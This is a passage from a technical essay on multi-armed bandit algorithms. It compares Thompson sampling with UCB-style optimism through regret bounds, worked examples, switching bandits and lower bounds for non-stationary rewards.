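Suppose the true means are 0.6 and 0.3, and the best arm fails on its first ten pulls. Its posterior is then Beta(1, 11), so the probability p that a sample from it exceeds 0.3 is $0.7^{11}$, or about 2%, and the average wait for such a sample is about 50 rounds. But the probability of ten failures in a row is only about 1 in 10,000. Each further failure makes the wait about 1.4 times longer and the run of failures 2.5 times less likely, so long waits add little to the average. The proof has to make this trade-off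 precise for every possible record of successes and failures on the best arm.

The follow-up paper *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) added a regret bound of order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$ that does not depend on the gap $\Delta$. This bound remains useful when the gap is small, whereas the $1/\Delta^3$ term makes the earlier bound too large to be informative.

Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, showed that the method also attains the best possible constant for Bernoulli arms. For every ε > 0, they proved that

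$$R(T)\le(1+\varepsilon)\sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\frac{\Delta_i(\ln T+\ln\ln T)}{d(\mu_i,\mu^*)}+C,$$

where C depends on ε and the means but not on T. The leading term matches the Lai and Robbins bound.

Their proof could not treat the draw as an optimistic estimate, because even after many pulls the best arm's draw falls below its true mean about half the time. The usual argument for UCB needs such underestimates to be rare. They therefore compared the draw with a lower threshold, $\mu_1-\sqrt{6\ln t/N_1(t)}$, where $N_1(t)$ is the number of pulls of the best arm. They also had to prove that the player rarely neglects that arm for long.

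The constant C limits the practical value of the bound. With means of 0.6 and 0.3, T = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the leading term of the bound is about 68 pulls of the worse arm, but one part of the constant alone adds 2,500. The theorem describes how regret grows in the long run, so the evidence for good performance over ordinary horizons comes from experiments, including some by Kaufmann, Korda and Munos in which Thompson sampling beat both KL-UCB and Bayes-UCB.

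### The Russo and Van Roy decomposition

Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, found a much shorter route from optimism to Thompson sampling. They used Bayesian regret, which is regret averaged over problems drawn from the prior. Let $A^*$ be the truly best arm, and let $U_t(a)$ be any upper bound that one could calculate from the record $H_t$. Then

$$\mathbb E[\mu_{A^*}-\mu_{A_t}]=\mathbb E[U_t(A_t)-\mu_{A_t}]+\mathbb E[\mu_{A^*}-U_t(A^*)].$$

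The proof uses probability matching, which means that $A_t$ and $A^*$ have the same distribution given the record. The bounds $U_t(a)$ are fixed numbers given the record, so $U_t(A_t)$ and $U_t(A^*)$ have the same expected value, and adding one and subtracting the other changes nothing. In the running example, UCB1's indices are 0.91 for A and 0.99 for B. Thompson sampling pulls B with probability 0.75%, and B is the best arm with the same probability, so the expected index is about 0.91 for both the pulled arm and the best arm.

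The first term on the right measures how far the bound lies above the mean of the arm pulled, and it shrinks as data accumulate. The second term is positive only if the bound tends to fall below the best arm's mean, which is rare when the bound is valid. An optimistic method has a similar decomposition, but only for the bound it uses. For Thompson sampling, the equation holds for every bound, so the proof can use the best one available even though the player never computes any.

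Using confidence intervals that contain a given arm's mean in every round with probability at least 1 − 1/T, Russo and Van Roy proved that for K arms with rewards between 0 and 1,

$$\text{Bayesian regret}\le 2\min\{K,T\}+4\sqrt{KT(2+6\ln T)}.$$

After n pulls of an arm, the width of its confidence interval is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, so the sum of the widths over N pulls is proportional to $\sqrt N$. The total over K arms is largest when the player divides the T rounds equally, which gives $K\sqrt{T/K}=\sqrt{KT}$. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, the full bound is about 4,300, so it too is more useful as a growth rate than as a forecast. The bound holds for any prior, including one that makes the arms dependent.

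In *Variational Bayesian Optimistic Sampling*, O'Donoghue and Lattimore (2021) defined a set of Bayesian "optimistic" policies that includes Thompson sampling. They proved that every policy in the set has Bayesian regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithmic factors.

### What the Bayesian guarantee leaves out

Regret can be high on the particular problem a player faces even when Bayesian regret, its average over the prior, is low. If Bayesian regret is at most g, problems where regret exceeds 100g have at most 1% of the prior probability, but the player may face one of them. The theorem of Kaufmann, Korda and Munos avoids this difficulty because it holds for every fixed set of means, though only for Bernoulli arms and a uniform prior.

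The guarantee also assumes that the problem was drawn from the player's prior. Russo and Van Roy showed that a wrong prior multiplies the bound by at most the largest ratio of the true prior density to the assumed one. Suppose a player assumes that click rates are uniform between 0 and 1, but they are really uniform between 0 and 0.1. The ratio is 10 for each arm, which multiplies to 100 for two arms and 10 billion for ten. A large factor weakens the bound but doesn't imply that the method performs badly. In one of Chapelle and Li's simulations, the best arm had a mean of 0.1 and the others had means of 0.08, and Thompson sampling with a uniform prior still beat UCB.

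If the assumed prior gives no probability to the true problem, the factor is infinite and the guarantee disappears. This happens when a player assumes fixed means and the means then switch.

### Tilted sampling

*The Tilted Sampling Problem* (Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh, 2026) also uses confidence widths to connect the two methods, starting from a known result. Let $w_t(a)$ be the width of arm a's confidence interval in round t. The regret of UCB on a fixed problem and the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling are both at most the expected sum of $w_t(A_t)$ over all rounds, plus a term for the chance that the confidence sets exclude the truth. That term is twice as large for Thompson sampling.

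Their new theorems concern a different goal, suited to systems that should produce varied outputs, such as text or image generators. The player tries to pull each arm with probability proportional to $e^{\beta\mu_a}$ instead of settling on the best one. A larger β favours the better arms more strongly, and the general version also allows unequal starting weights. Sampling regret is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the player's probabilities and these target probabilities, summed over rounds and divided by β. The optimistic method replaces the unknown means $\mu_a$ with upper bounds, and the Thompson method replaces them with a posterior draw.

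For both methods, Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh bounded sampling regret by the sum of the widths and also by β times the sum of the squared widths, again apart from the chance of failure. The squared widths shrink like 1/n, so their sum is of order log T. For fixed β, sampling regret therefore grows at most logarithmically, up to further logarithmic factors in the general theorem.

The proofs assume a fixed reward function, bounded rewards that the player observes directly, exact sampling from the required distribution, and confidence sets that fail with probability of order 1/T. The result for the Thompson method again holds on average over the prior.

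Ordinary regret can grow linearly even when sampling regret is logarithmic. With means of 0.6 and 0.3 and β = 10, the target gives the worse arm a probability of 4.7%. A player who matched the target would have no sampling regret but an ordinary regret of about 142 over 10,000 rounds. As β rises, the target concentrates on the best arm and the problem approaches an ordinary bandit. The logarithmic bound grows in proportion to β, so for a large enough β the bound of order $\sqrt T$ is smaller.

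### Optimistic Thompson sampling

A posterior draw can lower an arm's score as well as raise it, and lowering the score of an uncertain arm seems to serve no purpose. Optimistic Thompson sampling therefore replaces each draw with

$$\max\{\tilde\theta_i,\ \mathbb E[\theta_i\mid H_t]\},$$

so that no arm's score falls below its posterior mean. For switching bandits, *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits* (2021) gives a version that first moves the posterior mean a fraction ρ of the way towards 1/2, to allow for a possible change.

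Despite its name, this method explores less than ordinary Thompson sampling. In the running example, B is chosen only if its draw exceeds both A's draw and A's posterior mean of 0.598, so its chance of being chosen falls from 0.75% to roughly 0.3%. The method also explores less with any other number of arms. Given the same draws, it pulls the arm with the highest posterior mean if every draw falls below that mean, and otherwise chooses the same arm as ordinary Thompson sampling. The first case is unlikely when there are many arms.

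This may explain why experimental results differ on how much the optimistic version helps. In *Optimistic Bayesian sampling in contextual-bandit problems* (2012), it beat Thompson's method throughout tests on simulated problems and Yahoo news data. Chapelle and Li found only a marginal gain with ten arms.

Optimism can also make the number of pulls more predictable. For a modified form of Thompson sampling, *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) proves that the number of pulls of an inferior arm, divided by a suitable function of T, converges in probability to $2/\Delta^2$.

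### Proportional representation among hypotheses

Scott Garrabrant's *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* describes Thompson sampling as a voting system. Each hypothesis votes for the action that would be best if it were true, and its vote is weighted by its posterior probability. Thompson sampling then picks each action with probability equal to its share of the vote, whereas plurality voting would always pick the action with the largest share.

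Garrabrant derives these shares from a geometric average. Let $p_i$ be the weight of the hypotheses that favour arm i, and $q_i$ the probability of pulling it. Plurality voting maximises the ordinary average $\sum_i p_iq_i$, which puts all the probability on one arm. Thompson sampling maximises

$$\exp\left(\sum_i p_i\ln q_i\right),$$

and the maximum is at $q_i=p_i$. If any arm with some support had no chance of a pull, the geometric average would be zero. In the running example, the hypotheses that favour B have a weight of only 0.75%, but they still determine 0.75% of the pulls.

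Thompson sampling can help a player escape a false belief they would otherwise never test. Garrabrant imagines a hypothesis that matches the truth except in predicting that wolves will eat anyone who takes a certain action. A player who maximises expected reward may never take that action, and so never find out that there are no wolves. Thompson sampling takes it with probability equal to the total weight of the hypotheses under which it is best. Garrabrant sketches an argument that, if the true hypothesis has positive prior probability and its best action is clearly better than the rest, the probability of taking that action converges to 1.

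A comment on the post gives a counterexample involving a suitcase with a six-digit lock. A correct guess earns 10, a wrong guess earns 1, and passing earns 9. Passing is sensible when the combination is unknown, but Thompson sampling never passes, because it samples one combination and takes the best action for it, which is to guess that combination. Even if it never repeated a wrong guess, it would make about 500,000 wrong guesses on average, each earning 8 less than a pass. It would pass if a single hypothesis treated the combination as random, because passing would then have the highest expected reward. How uncertainty is divided into hypotheses can therefore change what the method does, even when the overall probabilities stay the same.

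## Which reward hypotheses each method tests

Optimism and Thompson sampling both pick the arm that is best under a single reward hypothesis, but they select that hypothesis differently.

Write $C_t$ for the confidence set in round t and $\theta_i$ for the mean that hypothesis θ gives to arm i. An optimistic player searches the whole set for the highest mean that any arm could have, then pulls that arm:

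$$A_t=\arg\max_i\ \max_{\theta\in C_t}\theta_i.$$

Thompson sampling replaces this search with a single posterior draw $\tilde\theta$, so that $A_t=\arg\max_i\tilde\theta_i$.

The optimistic player disregards how probable a hypothesis is, as long as it lies inside the set. A hypothesis barely inside the set can therefore decide the round, while one just outside has no effect. Thompson sampling has no such cut-off. It weights each hypothesis by its posterior probability.

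The optimistic hypothesis always assigns a high reward to the arm that the player pulls, so the next reward tests it. A posterior draw often leads to a pull that tests nothing new. In the running example, suppose the draw is 0.62 for A and 0.20 for B. The player pulls A, which they already know fairly well, and learns nothing about B. The posterior probability that a draw favours A is 99.25%, so most rounds go this way. The player still earns a good reward in those rounds, because A is very probably the better arm.

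### Joint extremes and over-exploration

Most optimistic methods compute a separate interval for each arm. The confidence set is then a box, and one of its most favourable hypotheses puts every arm at its upper limit at once. It can be very improbable that all the arms are that good. With Bayes-UCB at t = 120, each arm's mean exceeds its index with posterior probability 1/120. If the arms are independent, the probability that all of them do so is 1 in 14,400 for two arms and about 1 in 6 × 10²⁰ for ten.

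Osband and Van Roy (2017), in *On Optimistic versus Randomized Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that combining extremes in this way causes too much exploration. They study problems in which one decision leads to a series of rewards. In their first example, a player chooses between two roads. The high road gives a known reward of 1. The low road gives τ rewards in a row. The means of these rewards are unknown and independent, each with expected value 0 and standard deviation ε/√τ.

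Variances add, so the total value of the low road has standard deviation ε, however many steps there are. A well-designed optimistic method would add a bonus of cε to this total, where c sets the degree of optimism. But the usual methods add a bonus at every step, which gives

$$\tau\cdot\frac{c\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt\tau}=c\,\varepsilon\sqrt\tau.$$

The summed bonus is too large by a factor of √τ. With ε = 0.3, c = 2 and 25 steps, it is 3, while the correct bonus is 0.6. Because 3 is more than the sure reward of 1, the player takes the low road, although the chance that it is better is about 1 in 2,300. Thompson sampling takes the low road with exactly that probability, whether there are 25 steps or one. Reducing c would correct the bonus for 25 steps but make it too small for a single step.

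The same fault arises when one action can lead to many possible states. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, isolated it in a problem with no decisions. In each episode, the player moves at random to one of 2N states, each with a fixed reward of 0 or 1. A simple average over n episodes estimates the value to within about 1/√n, whatever N is. They generated 1,000 episodes and compared the estimates from UCRL2, a standard optimistic method, with those from posterior sampling. As N grew, the optimistic estimates became far too high, even when the method was given the true chance of reaching each state, while the posterior samples remained stable.

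In experiments on chains of up to 100 states, where only an unbroken series of correct moves earns a reward, posterior sampling was many orders of magnitude more efficient than UCRL2, even on fairly small chains. But UCRL2 also uses loose bounds on the individual transition probabilities, so these runs don't show how much of the difference comes from joint extremes. On another chain problem, *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) finds no advantage for randomisation over optimism. Both need a number of episodes proportional to the problem's length N, whereas a purely greedy method needs about $2^N$.

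Little of this argument applies to a simple bandit. The excess factor is the square root of the number of uncertain quantities that the player adds together, and pulling one arm involves only one unknown mean, so the factor is 1. The optimistic rule compares $\max_{\theta\in C_t}\theta_i$ across arms. Each of these values depends only on how far the set extends in one direction, so the rule never uses the whole corner. The player would choose the same arm if any confidence set were replaced by the smallest box that encloses it.

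Russo and Van Roy's regret bound for Thompson sampling with K arms uses a box-shaped set, yet it is of the same order as the bound for UCB. They also say that a UCB method may be preferable to sampling when a simple and efficient one exists. If an optimistic player explores a simple bandit too much, it is because the individual intervals are too wide.

The problem returns when the value of one choice depends on several unknowns. In a linear bandit, each arm's mean is a weighted sum of D shared unknowns. Osband and Van Roy note that optimism over a box-shaped set of plausible values increases regret by a factor of √D, and that finding the best arm over an ellipsoidal set, which fits the data better, can be computationally intractable. Thompson sampling only has to find the best arm for one sampled value of each unknown.

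### An arm the player has not seen for a while

The central case in a switching bandit is an arm the player hasn't pulled recently. Suppose the player knows that arm A has a mean of 0.6 and that arm B had a mean of 0.3 when they last pulled it, s rounds ago. In each round, B switches with probability 0.01, and its new mean is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. To keep the example simple, A never changes and a pull of B reveals its current mean.

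B has switched at least once with probability $1-0.99^s$, and a new mean is above 0.6 with probability 0.4. The chance that B is now better than A is therefore

$$P(\theta_B>0.6)=0.4\,(1-0.99^s).$$

After ten rounds, the possibilities are:

| What has happened to B | Probability | Arm pulled if Thompson sampling draws this |
|---|---|---|
| No switch, so its mean is still 0.3 | 90.4% | A |
| A switch, but its mean is now 0.6 or lower | 5.7% | A |
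| A switch, and its mean is now above 0.6 | 3.8% | B |

Thompson sampling pulls B with probability 3.8% in this round. The probability starts at 0.4% and rises slowly towards 40%, so the player may return to B at any time. The median wait is 19 rounds. About a tenth of waits end within 7 rounds, and about a tenth last longer than 34.

The optimistic method can use a fixed quantile of B's distribution as the upper bound. The 95% quantile exceeds 0.6 as soon as B has more than a 5% chance of being better than A. That happens at s = 14, so the player pulls A for 13 rounds and then pulls B for certain. With the 99% quantile, the chance only needs to exceed 1%, and the player returns to B at s = 3.

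Both methods depend on the same probability. Thompson sampling checks at random with a frequency equal to that probability, so the wait for a check has no upper limit. The quantile method uses the probability as a threshold, which leads to checks at fixed intervals.

The two kinds of check respond differently to the switching rate h. For small h, Thompson sampling's chance of pulling B is about 0.4hs in round s. These chances add up to about 0.2hs², so the median wait is roughly $\sqrt{\ln 2/(0.2h)}$. The quantile method waits until 0.4hs itself reaches the threshold, which takes a time proportional to 1/h. The exact waits are:

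| Switching rate | Thompson sampling, median wait | 95% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 19 | 14 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 59 | 134 | 26 |

At a switching rate of 0.01, a player using the 95% quantile returns to B sooner than one using Thompson sampling usually does. At 0.001, the player using Thompson sampling usually returns sooner. Saying that one method explores more is therefore misleading without giving the quantile and the switching rate.

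The table also shows how sensitive the optimistic method is to the quantile. At a rate of 0.01, moving from 95% to 99% makes checks almost five times as frequent. More extreme settings can stop the method from working at all:

- **Too high a quantile.** Even one round after the player saw B at 0.3, the chance that B is better than A is 0.4%. Bayes-UCB's quantile of 1 − 1/t passes 99.6% at round 250, and from then on the player would pull B in every round.
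- **Too low a quantile.** If A's mean were 0.96, the chance that B is better could never exceed 4%. With the 95% quantile, the player would never return to B, however long they had been away. Thompson sampling would still return occasionally.

Thompson sampling has no quantile to set, though it too depends on the assumed switching rate and on the prior for new means.

Checks take up more rounds when there are more arms. With nine arms like B, a player using the 95% quantile would check each one every 14 rounds, so 9 of every 14 rounds would be checks. Under Thompson sampling, if the player last saw all nine arms ten rounds ago, the chance of pulling one of them is about 30%. Neither method calculates whether a check is worth the reward given up to make it.

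### Hypotheses that neither method tests

If means never change in the model, h is zero, and the probability that B is better than A is zero for every s. Every posterior draw and every quantile of B's mean is 0.3. The player never returns to B under either method, because the hypothesis "B has improved" has zero posterior probability and is outside the confidence set. Thompson sampling's randomness doesn't help, since it can only draw hypotheses that the model allows.

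A player who uses a fixed-mean model and is uncertain about B may still check it, but not because B might have switched since the last pull. In the running example, Thompson sampling's chance of pulling B stays at 0.75% until the player observes new rewards. UCB1's bonus for B grows while the player pulls other arms, but at the same rate whether B switches every 50 rounds or never.

A switching model can also rule out a change. Under global switching, if the player knew that A's mean had not changed in the last s rounds, the player would also know that B's had not, so neither method would check B for a change.

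There is a further kind of test that both methods neglect. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism?*, constructed a linear bandit in which a poor arm gives valuable information about the others. There are two unknown numbers, a and b, whose true values are 1 and 0, and three arms with these means:

- **Arm 1:** a, which is 1.
- **Arm 2:** b, which is 0.
- **Arm 3:** (1 − ε)a + 8αεb, which is 1 − ε. Here α is a constant that sets the size of the confidence set.

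The player needs to know whether arm 3 is better than arm 1, which depends on b. Pulling arm 2 measures b directly. Each pull adds 1 to the regret, but the best possible regret is then about $128\alpha^2\ln T$, however small ε is. An optimistic player stops pulling arm 2 after about $4\alpha\ln T$ pulls because arm 2 can no longer plausibly be the best. The player then has to compare arms 1 and 3 through their own rewards, which are almost equal, so the regret is of order $\ln T/\varepsilon$. Lattimore and Szepesvári give a shorter argument that Thompson sampling fails in the same way.

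When means are fixed and the arms are independent, a reward gives information only about the arm that produced it, so this problem doesn't arise. It can arise when all the arms switch together. Suppose a third arm has produced no successes in 100 pulls. After a switch, its chance of success would average 0.5, so a single success would be strong evidence that every arm had changed. A's rewards are much less informative, since its chance of success would only go from 0.6 to an average of 0.5. Both methods still pull the third arm only if it might be the best one, and neither takes into account that pulling it could reveal a switch.

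### Runs of bad pulls and scattered ones

The contrast between scheduled and random checks also appears when means are fixed. Boone (2023), in *The Sliding Regret in Stochastic Bandits*, studied how bad pulls are distributed over time in a single run with two Bernoulli arms. The measure is the largest loss in any window of W rounds, far into the run:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\ \sum_{i=1}^{W}\left(\mu^*-\mu_{A_{t+i}}\right).$$

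For Thompson sampling, the largest regret that keeps recurring over a window of W pulls is Δ, the gap between the arms, whatever the length of the window. Late enough in a run, no window contains more than one bad pull. For UCB1, it is WΔ, the highest possible value, because windows that consist entirely of bad pulls keep occurring. If the arms were two drugs, UCB1 would repeatedly give several patients in a row the worse one.

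This happens because a success raises the worse arm's index and a failure lowers it. When a UCB1 player turns to the worse arm, the two arms' indices are almost equal, and the worse arm's bonus is about Δ. If the player has pulled that arm n times and its mean is $\mu_2$, a success raises the average by about $(1-\mu_2)/n$, while the extra pull reduces the bonus by only about $\Delta/(2n)$, so the player pulls the same arm again. A failure lowers both the average and the bonus, which often ends the run.

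Under Thompson sampling, the chance of pulling the worse arm in a late round t is roughly 1/t. A success on that arm raises the chance, but it remains very small, so the method rarely pulls the worse arm twice within a few rounds.

Most runs of bad pulls under UCB1 are short. Boone proved that, far enough into the game, the chance that a run lasts W pulls or more is at least $\mu_2^W$. For ten pulls, that bound is 11% if the worse arm has mean 0.8, but only 6 in a million if it has mean 0.3. With means of 0.6 and 0.3, Boone's formula gives an average run of at least 2.6 pulls, compared with one for Thompson sampling. In simulations with means of 0.9 and 0.8, the average for UCB1 came close to the formula's value.

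The pattern of pulls depends on how strongly the latest rewards affect the next choice. The result also covers KL-UCB and several other methods that rank arms by an index. One of these, IMED, uses an index that is not an upper confidence bound, so optimism itself is not the cause. Randomness alone doesn't guarantee scattered pulls either. Boone observed that EXP3, another randomised method, falls between the two patterns.

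These theorems describe the long run of a problem with fixed means, when the player has almost stopped pulling the worse arm. A method that allows for switches never reaches that state, so the theorems don't apply to it directly. But we can still calculate the effect of a single reward for the unseen arm. Suppose now that each pull of B is either a success or a failure, and that the player pulls B at s = 14, when B has a 5.3% chance of being better than A.

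| Reward from B | Chance in the next round that B is better | Player using the 95% quantile | Player using Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 13% | Pulls B again at once | Pulls B with probability 13% |
| Failure | 2% | Returns to B ten rounds after the check | Pulls B with probability 2% |

The quantile method again produces runs, which have an advantage here. If B has risen to 0.9, the first check will probably succeed, and the player then immediately pulls B again and collects more evidence. Under Thompson sampling, several rounds may pass before the next pull of B. But if B has not changed, it still succeeds 30% of the time, and after each success the optimistic player makes at least one more bad pull.

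### Two equally good arms

Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, studied how each method divides its pulls between two equally or nearly equally good arms. They ran 20,000 simulations of 10,000 pulls each, using two identical Bernoulli arms. UCB1 usually pulled each arm about half the time. Under Thompson sampling, the split varied greatly between runs, and in some runs one arm received almost all the pulls.

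For UCB, they proved that the split approaches one half whenever the gap is much smaller than $\sqrt{\ln T/T}$. When the gap is of that order, the better arm's share λ approaches a fixed value. One can find it by setting the two indices equal. With UCB1's bonus this gives

$$\Delta+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{\lambda T}}=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{(1-\lambda)T}}.$$

For a gap of 0.03 and 10,000 rounds, the share λ is about 72%. This share is predictable because a neglected arm has a larger bonus, so the player returns to it. But convergence is very slow, so individual runs can still differ noticeably from the limit.

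For Thompson sampling with uniform priors, Kalvit and Zeevi proved results for two extreme cases. If both arms always fail, the split approaches one half. If both always succeed, arm 1's share of the pulls is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. After $n_1$ pulls of arm 1 and $n_2$ of arm 2, the probability of pulling arm 1 next is

$$\frac{n_2+1}{n_1+n_2+2}\ \text{ if both always fail},\qquad \frac{n_1+1}{n_1+n_2+2}\ \text{ if both always succeed}.$$

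After eight pulls of arm 1 and two of arm 2, Thompson sampling picks arm 1 next with probability 25% if every pull failed and 75% if every pull succeeded. Failures favour the arm with fewer pulls, because its posterior is closer to the uniform prior and so has a higher mean. Successes favour the arm with more pulls, so an early imbalance tends to persist.

*Thompson Sampling: Precise Arm-Pull Dynamics and Adaptive Inference* (Han, 2026) extends the result to random rewards and any number of arms, for a version of Thompson sampling that uses normal distributions. An arm's share of the pulls stays random in the long run only if that arm ties with another for best. Some UCB-type methods that explore too little are also unstable, so a predictable split of the pulls requires an exploration bonus that is large compared with the noise in the rewards.

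With fixed means, an uneven split between equal arms adds no regret, but it could matter after a switch. Suppose both arms have mean 0.6 and one then improves to 0.9. A player who has rarely pulled that arm may take much longer to notice the improvement than one who has divided the pulls evenly. But the even split also leaves the improved arm with more old rewards, which hold down its average, so these theorems alone don't show which player would adapt faster.

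A test's result also depends on how often each arm was pulled before the switch. In one test in *NCCL-BOT* (2026), which applies bandit methods to communication between processors, the best and worst arms swap places. The new best arm then has the fewest pulls, and the paper notes that this favours optimistic methods. They would have less of an advantage if the switch improved a frequently pulled arm.

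Thompson sampling also behaves differently when its model allows for switches. The longer the player ignores an arm, the closer that arm's posterior gets to the uniform prior. If the other arm has a known mean of $\mu_A$, the chance of pulling the neglected arm approaches $1-\mu_A$. This limit is 90% when $\mu_A$ is 0.1 and 10% when $\mu_A$ is 0.9. High rewards make neglect last longer, as in Kalvit and Zeevi's two extreme cases, but the chance of returning to the neglected arm no longer shrinks towards zero.

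## How methods that keep all their data fail after a switch

UCB1 and ordinary Thompson sampling are full-history methods, which weight every past reward equally, however old. *Multi-armed Bandit, Dynamic Environments and Meta-Bandits* (Hartland, Gelly and colleagues, 2006) lists three changes that a player using such a method can face. The best arm's mean can change while it remains the best, the best arm can fall below another, or another arm can rise above it. Only the last two change which arm to pull, and they cause different failures. When the favoured arm gets worse, the player sees the poor rewards but old data outweigh them, whereas when a neglected arm gets better, the player has no evidence of the improvement until they pull that arm.

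### A favoured arm gets worse

Suppose the player has pulled arm A 500 times with an average of 0.6, and its mean then drops to 0.1. Arm B has an average and a true mean of 0.3. After m more pulls, A's average is expected to be

$$\frac{500\times0.6+0.1m}{500+m},$$

which falls to 0.3 only when m = 750. A player who simply compares averages would therefore make about 750 more pulls of the wrong arm, losing 0.2 each time, or 150 in total.

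That total does not depend on how far A falls. If A dropped only to 0.2, the delay would be 1,500 pulls at a loss of 0.1 each, for the same total of 150. In general, a player with n old pulls of A loses n times the amount by which A's old mean exceeded B's.

UCB1's exploration bonus reduces this failure but does not remove it. If B has had 60 pulls, the two arms' indices are about equal at the time of the switch. If both averages then followed their expected values, UCB1 would pull A about 520 times and B about 480 times in the next 1,000 rounds. A's average would still need 750 more pulls to reach 0.3, but these would be spread over about 1,900 rounds. In *Change Point Detection and Meta-Bandits for Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, Hartland, Baskiotis and colleagues (2007) call this slowness "inertia" in UCB1-Tuned. They note that the delay before the player tries another arm grows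 with that arm's apparent gap and its number of past pulls.

Thompson sampling has the same trouble because its posterior uses the same counts. Let B's record be 6 successes in 20 pulls, as in the running example. If that record stayed fixed, the chance of pulling B would change as follows:

| Further pulls of A since the switch | Expected average of A | Chance of pulling B in the next round |
|---|---|---|
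| 0 | 0.60 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 0.52 | 3% |
| 250 | 0.43 | 13% |
| 500 | 0.35 | 36% |

In practice the player would also pull B sometimes. Those pulls would narrow B's posterior around 0.3 and keep the chance of choosing B lower until A's average came close to 0.3.

The posterior also narrows while its centre is wrong. After the 750 extra pulls, A's posterior has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.013. The true mean of 0.1 is about 15 standard deviations away, so random draws have practically no chance of landing near it.

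Both methods fail in this way in simulations. Jones, Brennan and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Non-Stationary Means*, ran UCB on two arms that exchange roles halfway through. The estimate for the newly good arm adjusted quickly, but the estimate for the previously good arm did not, and regret kept climbing. Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò (2024), in *Sliding-Window Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Settings*, tested ordinary Thompson sampling on ten arms over 50,000 rounds, with the best arm alternating between two of them. Thompson sampling had the lowest regret of all the methods before the first switch, when using the full history was an advantage, but it did not adapt to the change and performed worse with each further switch.

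Keeping old data helps until the means change, so its effect on total regret depends on how often they change. Hartland and colleagues simulated a news site with six types of visitor. Over a million steps, UCB1-Tuned had a total regret of about 230,000, compared with about 60,000 for a version that gradually discounts old rewards. For the one type of visitor whose tastes never changed, UCB1-Tuned had a regret of about 400 and the discounted version about 7,300.

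### A neglected arm gets better

Garivier and Moulines proved that a method with low regret when nothing changes must risk missing such an improvement. They did this by measuring how much evidence each pull gives about a change. A simpler argument gives the same growth rates.

Suppose A is better than B by Δ, and let n be the expected number of pulls of B over T rounds if neither arm changes. Divide the T rounds into 2n equal blocks. In at least one block, the expected number of pulls of B is at most 1/2, so with probability at least 1/2 the player never pulls B in that block.

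Now suppose B becomes better than A by δ during that block only. Until the player pulls B there, every reward has the same distribution as if nothing had changed, so the player still misses the whole block with probability at least 1/2. The block lasts T/(2n) rounds, which gives

$$\text{regret with the change}\ \ge\ \frac12\cdot\delta\cdot\frac{T}{2n}=\frac{\delta T}{4n}.$$

If regret without a change is logarithmic, then n is of order log T and regret with the change is at least of order T/log T. In the next table, A has a mean of 0.6 and B has a mean of 0.3, which rises to 0.9 in the neglected block. The table assumes the player pulls B at the minimum rate given by Lai and Robbins.

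| Rounds T | Expected pulls of B without a change | Regret from those pulls | Length of the neglected block | Least expected regret if B improves there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 15 | 100 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 75 | 23 | 6,700 | 1,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 100 | 30 | 500,000 | 75,000 |

The guaranteed loss is small at 10,000 rounds but severe over long horizons, because the number of pulls hardly grows while the blocks become very long.

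The player could pull B more often, but that costs regret when B has not improved. Let R = Δn be this regret. The bound above then says that regret with the change is at least δΔT/(4R). If R is below $\sqrt T$, regret with the change is above order $\sqrt T$, so the larger of the two is always at least

$$\tfrac12\sqrt{\delta\Delta T}.$$

This limit applies to every policy, however it uses its data. Jones and colleagues give a version from Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook for two arms with normally distributed noise. If a policy has regret R on a fixed problem, and R grows more slowly than T, then for large enough T there is a problem with at most two switches on which its regret is at least T/(22R).

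*Tracking the Best Expert in Non-stationary Stochastic Environments* (2017) proves a similar bound for rewards with no randomness, so the difficulty does not come from noise. One arm always gives a reward of 0.5 and the other gives either 0 or 1, so a single pull reveals the second arm's current value. With Γ periods between switches, any bandit method can still be made to lose an amount of order $\sqrt{\Gamma T}$, because each check of the second arm while its reward is 0 loses 0.5.

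### What the lower bound means for Thompson sampling

Garivier and Moulines prove their theorem for deterministic policies but say that it extends easily to randomised ones. The block argument shows why, since it uses only the expected number of pulls and not their timing. A randomised schedule makes the exact round of the next pull unpredictable, but if pulls are rare on average, long gaps between them are still likely.

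Thompson sampling has logarithmic regret on every fixed pair of Bernoulli arms with different means, so the bound of order T/log T applies to it without further assumptions.

The risk depends strongly on B's old record. Suppose the player knows that A's mean is 0.6. If B has 6 successes in 20 pulls, Thompson sampling pulls it about once in 280 rounds. If B has 15 successes in 50 pulls, the average is the same, but Thompson sampling pulls it only about once in 100,000 rounds. UCB1 explores more. With means of 0.6 and 0.3, it would still pull B about once every 300 rounds around round 10,000. Russo and colleagues say Thompson sampling is efficient because it gradually discards arms that seem to underperform. This reduces regret while the means are fixed, but it makes the player slow to notice when a discarded arm improves.

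Forgetting old rewards helps with this failure only if the player also forgets rewards from the arms it is not pulling. Dynamic Thompson Sampling, an earlier method discussed in *Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (Raj and Kalyani, 2017), discounts past rewards only for the arm it has just pulled. If A stays the same while B improves, discounting A's rewards gives the player no new reason to try B. In the paper's simulations with four arms whose means rose and fell smoothly, the average regret per round of both Dynamic Thompson Sampling and ordinary Thompson sampling started low and then grew.

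### One switch noticed quickly and one slowly

Garivier and Moulines simulate both kinds of change with three Bernoulli arms over 10,000 rounds. Arm 1 has mean 0.5 and arm 2 has mean 0.3 throughout. Arm 3 starts at 0.4, jumps to 0.9 at round 3,000, and returns to 0.4 at round 5,000.

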